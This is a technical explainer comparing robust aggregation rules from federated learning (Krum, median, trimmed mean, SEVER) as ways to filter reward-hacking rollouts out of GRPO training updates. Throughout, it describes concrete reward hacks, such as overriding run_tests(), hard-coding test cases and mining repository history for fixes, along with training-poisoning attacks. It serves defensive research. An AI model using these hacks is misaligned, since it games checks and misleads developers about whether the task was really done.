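# What robust federated aggregation teaches about filtering reward-hacking gradients

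## How training averages many contributions, and why one bad contribution matters

Developers train large language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and an update to the model's parameters makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Each update averages over many attempts, often hundreds. Some attempts get their score by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, for instance by tampering with the tests meant to check them. The average includes these attempts too.

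Federated learning is a different kind of training with a similar weak point. Many participants, typically phones, each compute an update to a shared model from data that never leaves the device, and a server averages the updates. A faulty or hostile participant can send anything. Over about a decade, researchers have developed aggregation rules (functions that turn many contributions into one update) that withstand bad contributions better than the plain average, and they have proved how much corruption some of these rules tolerate. Whether any of this helps against reward hacking depends on how similar the two kinds of training are, which is easiest to see by comparing a single step of each.

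### One step of reinforcement learning

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because for any prompt x it gives a probability distribution over responses y, written π(y|x). A rollout is one complete attempt at a task sampled from the policy, together with the reward it earned. The reward is a proxy for what developers want, such as correct code or sound advice. They cannot measure that directly at the scale of training, so they reward something measurable that usually accompanies it, such as passing a set of tests.

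A widely used way of turning rewards into an update is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. The policy produces a group of G rollouts for the same prompt, and each one receives a reward r_i. A raw reward means little alone, since a high score may be routine on an easy problem and rare on a hard one. GRPO therefore compares each rollout with the others in its group:

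A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

The number A_i is the rollout's advantage. The older algorithm PPO gets its baseline from an extra network, which is usually about as large as the policy and has to be trained alongside it. GRPO uses the group mean instead, which takes little compute.

Next comes the vector. The gradient ∇log π(y_i|x_i) has one entry for every parameter of the model, and it points in the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the log-probability of response y_i fastest. Multiplying it by the advantage gives the rollout gradient, which is the rollout's whole contribution to the update. With N rollouts in the batch, the training program averages them and moves the parameters θ a small distance η along the result:

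g = (1/N) Σ A_i ∇log π(y_i|x_i),  θ ← θ + η g

The full GRPO objective also divides each rollout's term by the response length, clips changes in probability that grow too large, and adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model. With only one update per batch, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the clipping has no effect, and the gradient is a weighted average of directions, apart from the penalty's contribution.

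*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect of one term of that sum. To a first approximation, the term by itself changes the log-probability of its own response by η A_i ‖∇log π(y_i|x_i)‖², up to the 1/N factor from averaging. The squared length cannot be negative, so the sign of the advantage determines whether the response becomes more or less likely. If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and, as *RePO* (2025) points out, the training signal from that group vanishes.

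### A solution that replaces its own tests

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as a policy exploiting loopholes in the proxy reward it is trained on, without solving the underlying task. When this happens, the training score rises while performance on a clean test stays flat.

Programming tasks can be reward-hacked in many ways because the reward usually comes from running tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the common setup for larger projects, which combines an old version of a code repository, a bug report, and hidden tests that fail before the fix and pass after it. Known hacks include deleting the tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, and ending the program early with a success code.

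Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built a smaller version of the problem. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on programming puzzles, with 16 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt, for a total of 256 rollouts per step. In one puzzle, the model is asked for the median of two sorted lists and told that a function called run_tests() will evaluate its solution. A response earns 3.0 for passing and 0.5 for compiling. The loophole is that a response can define its own run_tests(), which replaces the real one. A response can therefore give a wrong method for the median, add a run_tests() that does nothing, and earn 3.5, the same reward as a correct solution.

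The model found the loophole during training, though the researchers had not prompted or fine-tuned it to exploit it. Some responses checked only a few hard-coded cases, some printed the test values without comparing them to anything, and some included a comparison helper that never reported an error.

The advantage formula shows how much one such rollout can affect the update. Suppose a puzzle is too hard for the current policy, and all 16 rollouts compile but fail. Every reward is 0.5, so every advantage is zero and the puzzle has no effect on the update. Now suppose one of the 16 overwrites the tests instead. Its reward is 3.5, the group mean rises to about 0.69, and its advantage is 3.87, while each of the other 15 gets −0.26. The update now favours the hack and counts against every honest attempt, meaning any attempt at the intended task, whether or not it succeeded. On a puzzle that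 half the group solves properly, each correct solution has an advantage of exactly 1, so the rare hack on a hard problem carries nearly four times the weight of an honest success on a moderate one. Part of that gap comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Ono and colleagues use a variant, Dr.GRPO, that omits this division, and there the ratio is a little under two.

A hack also reduces the advantage of honest successes in the same group. If three of the 16 rollouts solve the puzzle and the rest fail, each solution has an advantage of 2.08. If one of the failed rollouts instead gets full reward by hacking, the advantage of each real solution drops to 1.73. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) calls this a structural weakness of the method, because one unearned reward shifts the baseline and so changes the advantages of all the other rollouts.

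The damage also compounds, because an update that makes a hack more likely leads to more hacks in the next batch, which then contributes more terms pointing the same way. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems whose answers they had hidden in a fake problem number. Of the responses they counted as either hacks or honest solutions, more than 90% were hacks by around step 20.

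### One federated round

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning at Google. Phones hold data that would improve a model, such as everything their owners type, and much of it is too private to upload. So the training goes to the data. A server sends the current model to a random selection of clients, the participating devices. Each client k computes a gradient g_k on its own n_k examples and returns only that. The server averages the gradients, weighting each by its client's share of the n examples in total, and updates the model:

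w ← w − η Σ (n_k/n) g_k

The minus sign is there because federated training usually lowers a loss, whereas reinforcement learning raises a reward. Federated averaging, the version that became standard, reduces communication by having each client take several training steps locally before sending its result. Companies use the scheme for tasks such as next-word prediction on Google's Android keyboard and credit risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020, *FLTrust*).

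McMahan and colleagues knew that some clients in a deployed system would send corrupted updates, but left this problem outside the scope of their work. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues addressed it in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) for the closely related case of many worker machines reporting to one server. They borrowed the term "Byzantine" from distributed computing to describe a participant that may send any vector, through a fault or through malice. They also assumed the worst case, in which such a participant knows the server's aggregation rule and everyone else's vectors.

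### What one vector can do to an average

Real updates have millions or billions of entries, but two are enough to show the problem. If three honest clients send (4, 3), (3, 4) and (5, 5), their equally weighted average is (4, 4).

A fourth client tries to make the average (−4, −4), which would move the model in exactly the wrong direction. It multiplies this target by four, subtracts the sum of the honest vectors, (12, 12), and sends the result, (−28, −28). The average of the four vectors is then (−4, −4). To make the average (100, −100), it would send (388, −412). Blanchard and colleagues prove that if the server uses fixed, non-zero weights, a single Byzantine participant can make the weighted sum equal any vector. Weighting clients by how much data they have therefore doesn't prevent the attack. The client can also sabotage training without seeing the others' vectors. If it simply sends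 four times the second target, (400, −400), the average is (103, −97), close to the (100, −100) it wanted.

Adding honest clients does not help either, since the attacker only has to send a longer vector. In the backdoor attack that Cao and colleagues describe, malicious clients multiply their poisoned updates by a large factor so that averaging will not dilute them.

Two measurements describe what is odd about (−28, −28). The norm of a vector is its length, ‖v‖ = √(v_1² + v_2²) in two dimensions. Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores length:

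cos(u, v) = (u_1 v_1 + u_2 v_2) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The table shows both measures for the example, and also for a different fourth client that sends (5, −5).

| Client | Vector | Norm | Cosine similarity to (4, 4) | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (4, 3) | 5.0 | 0.99 | |
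| Honest | (3, 4) | 5.0 | 0.99 | |
| Honest | (5, 5) | 7.1 | 1.00 | |
| Fourth client, unbounded | (−28, −28) | 39.6 | −1.00 | (−4, −4) |
| Fourth client, ordinary length | (5, −5) | 7.1 | 0.00 | (4.25, 1.75) |

A server that checked only norms would catch (−28, −28). It could also shrink the vector to length 5, and the average would then be about (2.1, 2.1), which is shorter than it should be but points the right way. The vector (5, −5) would pass the same check because it is no longer than the honest (5, 5), yet it still turns the average by about 23 degrees. The server could detect it only by its direction, which is weaker evidence than length. McMahan and colleagues stress that one user's data is typically unrepresentative of the whole population, so a client whose update is at right angles to the others may just be a person who types in another language.

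Averaging is the natural choice when errors are accidental, because independent errors partly cancel. Their typical size in the average varies inversely with the square root of the number of contributions. But errors in the same direction don't cancel, so if a tenth of the contributions share an extra push, the average contains a tenth of that push, whether the batch holds 100 contributions or a million.

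### Rollouts as clients

*DeepSeekMath* noted that training methods of this family treat the reward as correct, and called for algorithms that can withstand noisy rewards. Its example was PRM800K, a dataset of mathematical reasoning in which about 20% of the labels are wrong despite careful annotation.

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) observe in *GEOALIGN* that most remedies adjust a rollout's weight according to its reward, even though two rollouts with similar rewards can push the policy in sharply different directions, and a few high-reward rollouts can dominate an update for the wrong reasons. Their method looks for rollouts at a large cosine distance from the batch consensus. It measures this distance on the model's hidden states, the internal activity behind a response, because calculating a separate gradient for every rollout takes a lot of compute.

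Methods from the federated literature could go further by acting on the update itself. Each rollout corresponds to a client, and its gradient, A_i ∇log π(y_i|x_i), corresponds to the client's update. Hacking rollouts correspond to corrupted clients, although nobody chooses their gradients to sabotage training. The training program then replaces the plain average with a robust aggregation rule, or filters out suspect gradients before averaging, so that the policy learns from the honest rollouts and the hacks have little or no effect on it.

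## Stating the filtering problem: what counts as a client and who is honest

A training program could treat each rollout as a client, but it could also filter single tokens, the whole group of rollouts for one prompt, or everything from one training environment, meaning a task or set of tasks together with its files, tools and checker. These units differ greatly in how well they satisfy the assumptions that robust federated methods make about clients. The developer also has to decide which rollouts count as honest, and some are hard to classify.

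### Token, rollout, prompt group or environment

The table compares the units by whether the training program can recognise the same unit in later steps, how much honest units differ from each other, and whether most units are likely to be clean. The counts are for the Qwen3-4B coding runs. *Steering RL Training*, which describes experiments in that environment, gives a maximum response length of 1,536 tokens.

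| Unit | Number per step | Lasting identity | Differences between honest units | Mostly clean? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Up to 393,216 | None | Very large | Probably, even inside a hack |
| Rollout | 256 | None | Large, since tasks differ and some attempts fail | Early in training |
| Prompt group | 16 | Partial: the prompt returns with new rollouts | Large, since tasks differ | Only while hacks are very rare |
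| Environment | 1 | Yes | Very large across kinds of task | Often, if each task has its own checker |

Lasting identity matters because gradients are noisy. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, consider an attacker who adds a push to each vector that is small enough to pass for noise in any single round but accumulates over many. If the server can link each client's vectors across rounds, it can average them, which shrinks the noise and leaves the push visible. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that if the server instead treats every round separately, its worst-case error never falls below a floor proportional to εσ², where ε is the contamination fraction (the share of corrupted contributions) and σ² is the variance of the gradient noise. The floor applies to every algorithm if the corrupted clients can change from round to round.

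In some federated learning settings the server can build up a history for each client, and in others it cannot. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) distinguishes cross-silo training, typically among 2 to 100 organisations that can join every round, from cross-device training, where the server draws a fresh sample of phones each round. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) assumes that phones have no identifier and may take part only once, and it describes algorithms that keep a record for each client as suitable for cross-silo training.

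A rollout is like a phone that reports once, while an environment is more like an organisation, since it can supply rollouts throughout training. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) notes that defences that use information from earlier rounds need clients to keep the same identity, while memoryless rules need only a cap on the number of bad contributions in each round. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) likewise says that methods relying on a long history are vulnerable when identities change. A filter that treats rollouts as clients therefore has to use a memoryless rule, which has a weaker guarantee.

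Records kept by environment would be informative, because whether a reward can be hacked often depends on the environment. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) told models to look for ways to pass the checkers for 1,860 command-line tasks from public benchmarks without solving the tasks as intended. After more than 40,000 trials and a more intensive second round, they confirmed that 331 tasks, about 18%, were hackable. The exploits were specific to each task. The true share could be higher, because the models may have missed loopholes in the other tasks.

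Models that nobody has told to cheat also hack some tasks far more than others. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI testing organisation METR, reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs across one set of tasks, HCAST, but in every run of one task from another set, RE-Bench. METR suggests that hacking may have been so common on RE-Bench because the model could see the scoring function, though those tasks may also have been harder.

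*Coding or Cheating?* describes a flaw in a coding environment that gives the model the same chance to cheat in every rollout. Developers usually build such an environment by copying a whole repository and resetting it to a point before some bug was fixed. If they do this carelessly, the later history stays in the copy, and the model may be able to recover the fix from it.

The obvious alternative to filtering gradients is to repair the environment. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), hardening the environments cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8%, and task success barely changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after). But developers have to find a loophole before they can close it, and Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) argue in *SimHack* that hardening gets more difficult as environments become more complex. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring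 2026, hacks and misconfigurations were appearing faster than the company could filter or fix them. The company then froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and reinstated each one only after fixing it. A gradient filter would be useful mainly for the flaws that such a review misses.

Environments are poor units for the filtering itself, though. A hackable environment can still produce mostly honest rollouts, and dropping its whole gradient would discard them. Honest environments also differ so much that an unusual gradient is weak evidence of a flaw. An update that improves mathematical proofs, for example, is unlikely to resemble one that improves medical advice. Clean environments also may not be the majority. Bercovich and colleagues studied tasks that each had their own checker,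 whereas all the problems in the Qwen3-4B runs share one loophole, so no environment there is clean. The toy environments in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) fall in between, since they mix hackable prompts with unhackable ones.

Prompt groups have a different weakness as clients, because a small share of hacked rollouts can contaminate most of them. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studies GRPO on real clients, which are separate machines that generate rollouts and exchange them as text. In the paper's vertical arrangement, each machine supplies whole groups for prompts it chooses. In the horizontal arrangement, each machine supplies a few of the rollouts in every group. Reward hacking looks more like the horizontal case, because hacks turn up among honest attempts at the same prompt. If 10% of rollouts are hacks and they fall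 evenly and independently across prompts, 81% of groups of 16 contain at least one. A hack rate just above 4% contaminates half the groups.

A token is the smallest unit that could count as a client. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a rollout gradient splits exactly into token gradients, each multiplied by the same advantage. In principle, a filter could keep the ordinary code in a hack and remove only the lines that define a fake run_tests(), but it would need information beyond the reward to identify those lines. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from Prime Intellect, a company that hosts model training, estimates that each rollout supplies effectively one bit of signal, namely whether it did better or worse than the group average.

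It is probably best to decide what enters the update rollout by rollout and to keep records for each environment. A program could then apply a stricter test to rollouts from an environment with many past hacks. It could also keep records for recurring prompts, but these would hold little data because each prompt recurs so rarely. Deng and colleagues, for example, use 992 problems for one of their two loopholes, and at 16 prompts per step, one pass through them takes 62 steps.

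### Which rollouts are honest

*Steering RL Training* counts a response as a hack if its code fails the real tests but passes a run_tests() that the response defines. After training with the loophole and no countermeasures, 14% of responses to the evaluation problems were correct but overwrote the tests anyway. Deng and colleagues study the same loophole with a stricter rule, under which a response can count as a hack even if its code passes every real test.

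If an honest rollout is one that attempts the intended task, these responses are honest. But GRPO applies one advantage to the whole response, so the update makes both the solution and the override more likely. Blagoev and colleagues use this in an attack where a malicious machine puts the phrase "All hail to the thief" in front of correct solutions to mathematics problems. The solutions still earn full reward, and the other machines' models learn to write the phrase.

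Failed hacks pose the opposite problem. On one programming task, METR saw models try to read answer files that did not exist. METR counted this as reward hacking, though it said it was unclear whether looking for nonexistent answers is cheating. In training, such an attempt would usually earn a low reward and a negative advantage, so the update would make similar attempts less likely. A filter that removed every attempted hack would also remove this correction.

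For a gradient filter, the effect of a contribution matters more than how the behaviour is labelled. The main target is a rollout whose positive advantage comes from something other than work on the task. The developer should decide separately how to treat correct solutions that also tamper with the tests, and should do so before measuring a filter's accuracy, because the decision changes which removals count as mistakes.

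### Two hacks in a group of sixteen

Suppose a group of 16 rollouts contains two hacks, one honest success and 13 honest failures, and the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing. Three rollouts pass, so the mean reward is 3/16 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is √(0.1875 × 0.8125) = 0.390. Each passing rollout has an advantage of 0.8125/0.390 = +2.08, and each failure has −0.1875/0.390 = −0.48.

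| Kind of rollout | Number | Reward | Advantage of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack | 2 | 1 | +2.08 | +4.16 |
| Honest success | 1 | 1 | +2.08 | +2.08 |
| Honest failure | 13 | 0 | −0.48 | −6.24 |

Of the 16 rollouts, 14 are honest and 2 (12.5%) are hacks, but the hacks carry two thirds of the positive weight. They are also the majority of the responses that the update makes more likely, so a rule that follows the majority of those responses would favor the hacks. A rule that follows the majority of all 16 rollouts would favor the failures instead, and the one honest success would look as unusual as the hacks.

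The hacks also lower the advantage of the honest success, from 3.87 to 2.08. This doesn't happen in a federated round, where each client computes its gradient independently. The order of operations therefore matters. If a perfect filter removes the two hacks after the program has computed the advantages, the remaining weights sum to −4.16, and the honest success still has only 2.08. If the filter removes them first, the program normalises over the other 14 rollouts. The success then gets 3.61, each failure gets −0.28, and the weights sum to zero as they should.

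The same calculation works for any rates. Let p be the share of rollouts that hack and s the success rate of the others. If every hack earns full reward, the hacks' share of rewarded rollouts is

p / (p + (1 − p)s)

In the example, p is 2/16 and s is 1/14, so the share is two thirds. When p and s are both 0.1, the share is 53%. Hacks outnumber honest successes when p exceeds s/(1 + s), so on hard tasks, where s is small, they can do so even at a very low hack rate.

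| Honest success rate s | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 84% | 92% |
| 10% | 9% | 34% | 53% |
| 50% | 2% | 10% | 18% |

Within one group, this is also the hacks' share of the positive weight, since all rewarded rollouts have the same advantage. Across a batch the two can differ, because the advantage depends on the fraction q of the group that earns the reward. Each rewarded rollout has an advantage of √((1 − q)/q), so the group's total positive weight is proportional to √(q(1 − q)), which is largest when half the group is rewarded. Blagoev and colleagues similarly find that, in theory, their attack works best when half of a group's rollouts are malicious.

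Several experiments fit the formula's main implication, that honest success limits hacking. Wong and colleagues found that adding easier problems can reduce reward hacking. Deng and colleagues found that training on easy prompts first and hard ones later led to hacking sooner than many other orders did. They suggest that correct rollouts were too rare by the end to compete with the hacks. A high hack rate before training did not reliably mean that hacking took over earlier, which also makes sense if p is only half of the calculation.

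Prime Intellect varied the difficulty more directly. It trained a small Llama model to write short texts under rules such as using no commas, and secretly rewarded the word "silver". When the visible part of the reward required following every rule at once, which the model almost never managed, half the responses contained "silver" by step 38. When the model earned partial credit for each rule, reaching half took 58 steps, and with two fewer rules it took 77.

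A task that was too easy also sped up the hack, to 47 steps, which the formula does not predict. In that experiment the secret reward was added to the visible one, so once every response satisfied the visible rule, only "silver" could make one response score higher than another. The formula covers hacks that replace a solution, as a fake run_tests() does, but not hacks that add a bonus to one.

### How hacks differ from Byzantine clients

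A Byzantine client can break the protocol, whereas a hacking rollout follows it in the sense that the program correctly computes the gradient from a wrong reward. The closest federated equivalent is data poisoning, which Cao and colleagues distinguish from attacks where clients craft the update itself. Data poisoning is the weaker attack, and a defence built for the worst case may be a poor match for it.

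Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, analyse workers who have wrong labels but otherwise do everything correctly, such as email users who mark spam as legitimate. They assume that the poisoned gradients stay within a fixed distance of the true gradient, and prove that the plain average has a better error bound than leading robust rules when the honest workers' data differ enough. Honest rollouts differ a lot, so this is a serious warning for anyone about to replace the average. It is not decisive, because training on hacks leads to more hacks, which does not happen with wrong labels.

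The limit on distance is at least plausible for rollouts. A hack contributes its advantage times the gradient of a response that the policy actually produced, so it cannot contribute an arbitrary vector such as (−28, −28). In a group of G rollouts, no advantage can exceed √(G − 1), which is 3.87 for a group of 16. An honest rollout can reach the same value if it is the only success in its group. Checking for oversized contributions stops the crudest federated attacks, but it is therefore unlikely to separate hacks from honest rollouts.

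One policy also produces both kinds of rollout. A server that identifies a malicious phone can exclude it and keep the honest ones, but a training program has no separate honest participant to keep, since the next batch comes from the same parameters as the last hack. For the same reason, a hack on one prompt can encourage hacks on others. Deng and colleagues fitted a model of this spread to recorded training runs and ranked prompts by how strongly hacking on each one raised hacking elsewhere. The three highest-ranked prompts were unrelated programming problems, but the sample responses all took shortcuts, such as returning fixed answers for a few inputs.

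Hacks tend to resemble one another, which increases their influence. In the same group of 16, suppose for simplicity that every response's log-probability gradient has length 1, that the two hacks point the same way, and that the 13 failures are at right angles to each other. The hacks add up to a vector of length 4.16. The failures have more total weight, but because they point in different directions, their sum has length only 0.48 × √13 = 1.73. The honest success contributes a vector of length 2.08.

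Real gradients are less tidy, and the resemblance has limits. Bercovich and colleagues placed 2,243 of their 3,632 hacking trajectories in one broad category, code that passes the tests without implementing any real logic. Other trajectories replaced system programs or tampered with timers. Hacks within one environment are probably much more alike than hacks from different environments.

Similarity between gradients can help a filter or mislead it. LFighter, a federated defence described by Peng and colleagues, sorts gradients into clusters and discards the smaller, denser ones. It works well only when the honest workers have similar data. Rules that look for the middle of the contributions can instead favour a dense group. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a classifier on images of digits, half of them from one class and a quarter from another, with no malicious clients. Under median-type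 rules, the classifier learned only those two of the ten classes, because gradients from the same class lay close together and outnumbered the rest. A tight cluster of reward-hacking gradients could have the same effect if it were large enough.

The share of hacks also changes during training. Formal models usually fix a limit on the corrupted share in advance. For reinforcement learning, *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) assumes that an adversary corrupts at most a fraction ε of episodes. With reward hacking, ε depends on earlier updates. Before the Qwen3-4B runs, hacks and attempted hacks together made up 0.09% of responses, and afterwards hacks alone made up about 79%. In one of Prime Intellect's experiments, a secret reward for the word "Tuesday" in stories about an ancient forest raised the word's frequency from 0.16% to 47.7%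 in 100 steps.

Deng and colleagues define the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half the sampled rollouts are hacks. From that point, honest rollouts are no longer a majority, and a rule that relies on an honest majority may start to discard them, so it has to work while hacks are still rare.

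## Choosing an aggregation rule: Krum, trimmed mean, median and spectral filtering

A robust aggregation rule takes n contributions and returns one vector that should be close to the average of the honest ones, without being given which ones are honest. Most rules need the user to supply f, an upper limit on the number of corrupted contributions. The rules differ mainly in what they treat as suspicious.

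Seven short vectors are enough to show how these rules differ. The five honest ones are (2, 3), (3, 4), (4, 4), (3, 5) and (13, 4), the last from an unusual but legitimate task. Their average is (5, 4). The two corrupted vectors are both (5, −5), as might happen if two rollouts used the same hack. The plain average of all seven is (5, 1.43), 2.57 away from the honest average.

### Krum

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, returns the one contribution that lies closest to its neighbours. The server gives each vector V_i a score

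s(i) = Σ ‖V_i − V_j‖², summed over the n − f − 2 vectors V_j nearest to V_i

and uses the vector with the lowest score as the update. The sum leaves out distant vectors for a reason. If it covered all of them, most of the corrupted clients could send vectors far away, which would drag the overall average towards them, and the last corrupted client could send exactly that average. The average always has the smallest total squared distance to everything, so the server would choose it.

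In the example f is 2, so each vector's score is the sum of the squared distances to its three nearest neighbours. Krum selects (3, 4), which has the lowest score, 4, from squared distances of 1, 1 and 2. The two corrupted vectors are identical, so each has one neighbour at distance zero, but the next two are far away and bring its score to 155. The honest vector (13, 4) has the highest score, 282. Krum's output avoids the corrupted pair but is 2 away from the honest average, because it ignores six of the seven contributions.

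MultiKrum reduces this waste by averaging the m vectors with the lowest scores. With m = 5, it keeps the four ordinary honest vectors and one of the corrupted ones, since its score of 155 is lower than 282. The result is (3.4, 2.2), which is worse than Krum's.

Blanchard and colleagues prove that Krum works if 2f + 2 < n, so it tolerates corruption of just under half. They assume that the honest vectors are independent draws from one distribution centred on the true gradient g, and that

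η(n, f) · √d · σ < ‖g‖

where d is the number of parameters, √d · σ is the typical distance of an honest vector from g, and η is a factor that grows with n and f. This is a demanding condition. For 256 contributions with 25 corrupted, η is about 44, so the true gradient would have to be 44 times as long as an honest vector's typical distance from it. A federated client can reduce its noise by averaging over more examples before it reports, but a single rollout has nothing to average.

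### Coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that handle each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the clients' values for each parameter. The trimmed mean discards the largest fraction β and the smallest fraction β of those values and averages the rest.

In the example, the sorted first entries are 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 13 and the sorted second entries are −5, −5, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5. The median is (4, 4), at a distance of 1 from the honest average. A trimmed mean that drops two values at each end gives (4, 3.67), at a distance of 1.05. Both are closer to the honest average than Krum's result, but both still lose most of the influence of (13, 4).

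Yin and colleagues tested the median and trimmed mean on handwritten digits spread over 40 machines. On 5% of the machines, they replaced every label y with 9 − y, so a 0 became a 9. A simple classifier trained with plain averaging dropped from 88.0% to 76.8% accuracy, while the median kept it at 87.2% and the trimmed mean at 86.9%. The machines held random samples of the same data, so the honest gradients were similar.

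Suppose each of m machines holds k examples and a fraction ε of the machines is corrupted. Ignoring dimension and logarithmic factors, the trimmed mean's error is of order ε/√k + 1/√(mk), and Yin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate for a standard class of problems. The trimmed mean requires light tails, meaning that extreme values are very rare, and its trimming fraction β must be at least ε. The median's error has an extra term of order 1/k, but the median needs no estimate of ε and only requires that the gradient entries are not too skewed. A rollout resembles a machine with a single example, so k is 1 and the error from corruption cannot shrink with more local data.

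These guarantees weaken quickly as models grow. The trimmed mean's full error bound is proportional to d, the number of parameters. The median's theorem has a condition that fails whenever there are more parameters than machines, so it gives no guarantee for 256 rollouts from a model with 4 billion parameters. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares the rules assuming only that honest gradients have variance of at most σ² in any direction. Coordinate-wise rules can then be wrong by about σ√(εd), while the best possible error is about σ√ε. The ratio between these errors, √d, is about 63,000 for 4 billion parameters.

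A coordinate-wise rule handles each parameter separately. A corrupted group can shift every entry by an amount δ that is normal for that entry, so none of the values stands out as an outlier, but a shift of δ in all d entries has length δ√d.

### Spectral filtering

A group of corrupted gradients can move the average a long way only if the gradients are large and point in roughly the same direction. They then add a lot of variance along that direction. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, use this to find them. Their algorithm, SEVER, works as follows:

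1. Subtract the average gradient ḡ from every gradient g_i.
2. Stack the results as the rows of a matrix and compute its top right singular vector v, which is the direction of length 1 along which the gradients vary most.
3. Score each gradient by its squared projection, τ_i = ((g_i − ḡ) · v)².
4. Remove the gradients with the highest scores, and repeat.

The version with a proof chooses the cut-off at random and stops once the remaining scores are small. In their experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues instead removed a fixed fraction in each of a fixed number of rounds. They trained the model to completion before each round of filtering and retrained it afterwards, but the same steps can filter the gradients of a single update.

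In the example, the vectors vary most along the second entry, and v is about (0.03, 1.00). Each corrupted vector scores 41.3, and the next highest score is 12.3. The honest vector (13, 4) scores only 7.8, because it is unusual in a different direction. Removing the two highest-scoring vectors leaves exactly the honest ones, so the output is (5, 4), with no error.

If the honest gradients have variance of at most σ² in every direction, SEVER's error is of order σ√ε, with no dependence on d. The theorem covers any kind of corruption, but Diakonikolas and colleagues need a number of samples roughly proportional to d to guarantee its conditions. A batch of 256 rollouts is far too small by that standard. It could still be enough if the gradients occupied only a few directions, and *SALT* (2026) reports that rollout gradients in GRPO concentrate in a low-dimensional subspace throughout training.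 That concentration is also a problem, because Diakonikolas and colleagues say that real data often has a few directions of large variance and many of small variance, and they list this as a case that SEVER needs to handle better.

The SEVER experiments covered corruption between 0.5% and 10%. On a spam filter trained with 1% corrupted emails, SEVER's worst error was 7.3%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for other ways of removing outliers and 3% on clean data. At 3% corruption, a few attacks raised its error to as much as 13.5%. Some corrupted emails had a gradient of zero at first because the model classified them correctly, and SEVER could detect them only after it had removed others. A third round of filtering brought the error back to 7.4% or less.

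### When an honest contribution looks worse than the corrupted ones

Suppose the unusual honest vector is (23, 4) instead of (13, 4), while the corrupted pair is unchanged. The honest average is then (7, 4).

| Rule | Output with (13, 4) | Distance from (5, 4) | Output with (23, 4) | Distance from (7, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (5, 1.43) | 2.57 | (6.43, 1.43) | 2.63 |
| Krum | (3, 4) | 2.00 | (3, 4) | 4.00 |
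| MultiKrum, m = 5 | (3.4, 2.2) | 2.41 | (3.4, 2.2) | 4.02 |
| Median | (4, 4) | 1.00 | (4, 4) | 3.00 |
| Trimmed mean | (4, 3.67) | 1.05 | (4, 3.67) | 3.02 |
| SEVER, top two removed | (5, 4) | 0.00 | (4, 0.6) | 4.53 |

The plain average is now the most accurate rule. SEVER goes from best to worst because the honest vector (23, 4) creates more variance than the corrupted pair does. SEVER removes that vector and the honest (2, 3), and keeps both corrupted vectors. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean wrongly give the same output as before, even though the honest average has moved.

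This effect explains Peng and colleagues' result that averaging can beat robust rules when honest clients' data differ enough. It also appears in practice. In *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023) compared eight rules under five attacks. No rule worked in every case, and some failed even without an attacker when clients had different data.

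### Why no rule can fully solve this

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, measure a rule's quality by a number κ. A rule F has robustness coefficient κ if, for every set S of n − f contributions that might be the honest ones,

‖F − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) Σ_{i∈S} ‖x_i − x̄_S‖²

where x̄_S is the average of that set. In words, the squared error is at most κ times the variance among the honest contributions. No rule can have κ below f/(n − 2f).

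Suppose that of 100 contributions, 10 are at −1, 80 are at 0 and 10 are at +1, and that up to 10 are corrupted. The honest average is −0.11 if the corrupted ones are those at +1, and +0.11 if they are those at −1. Because the contributions look the same in both cases, any output is wrong by at least 0.11 in one of them. A million contributions in the same proportions would be just as ambiguous. When training a policy, one group of 10 could come from reward hacks and the other from a rare honest skill.

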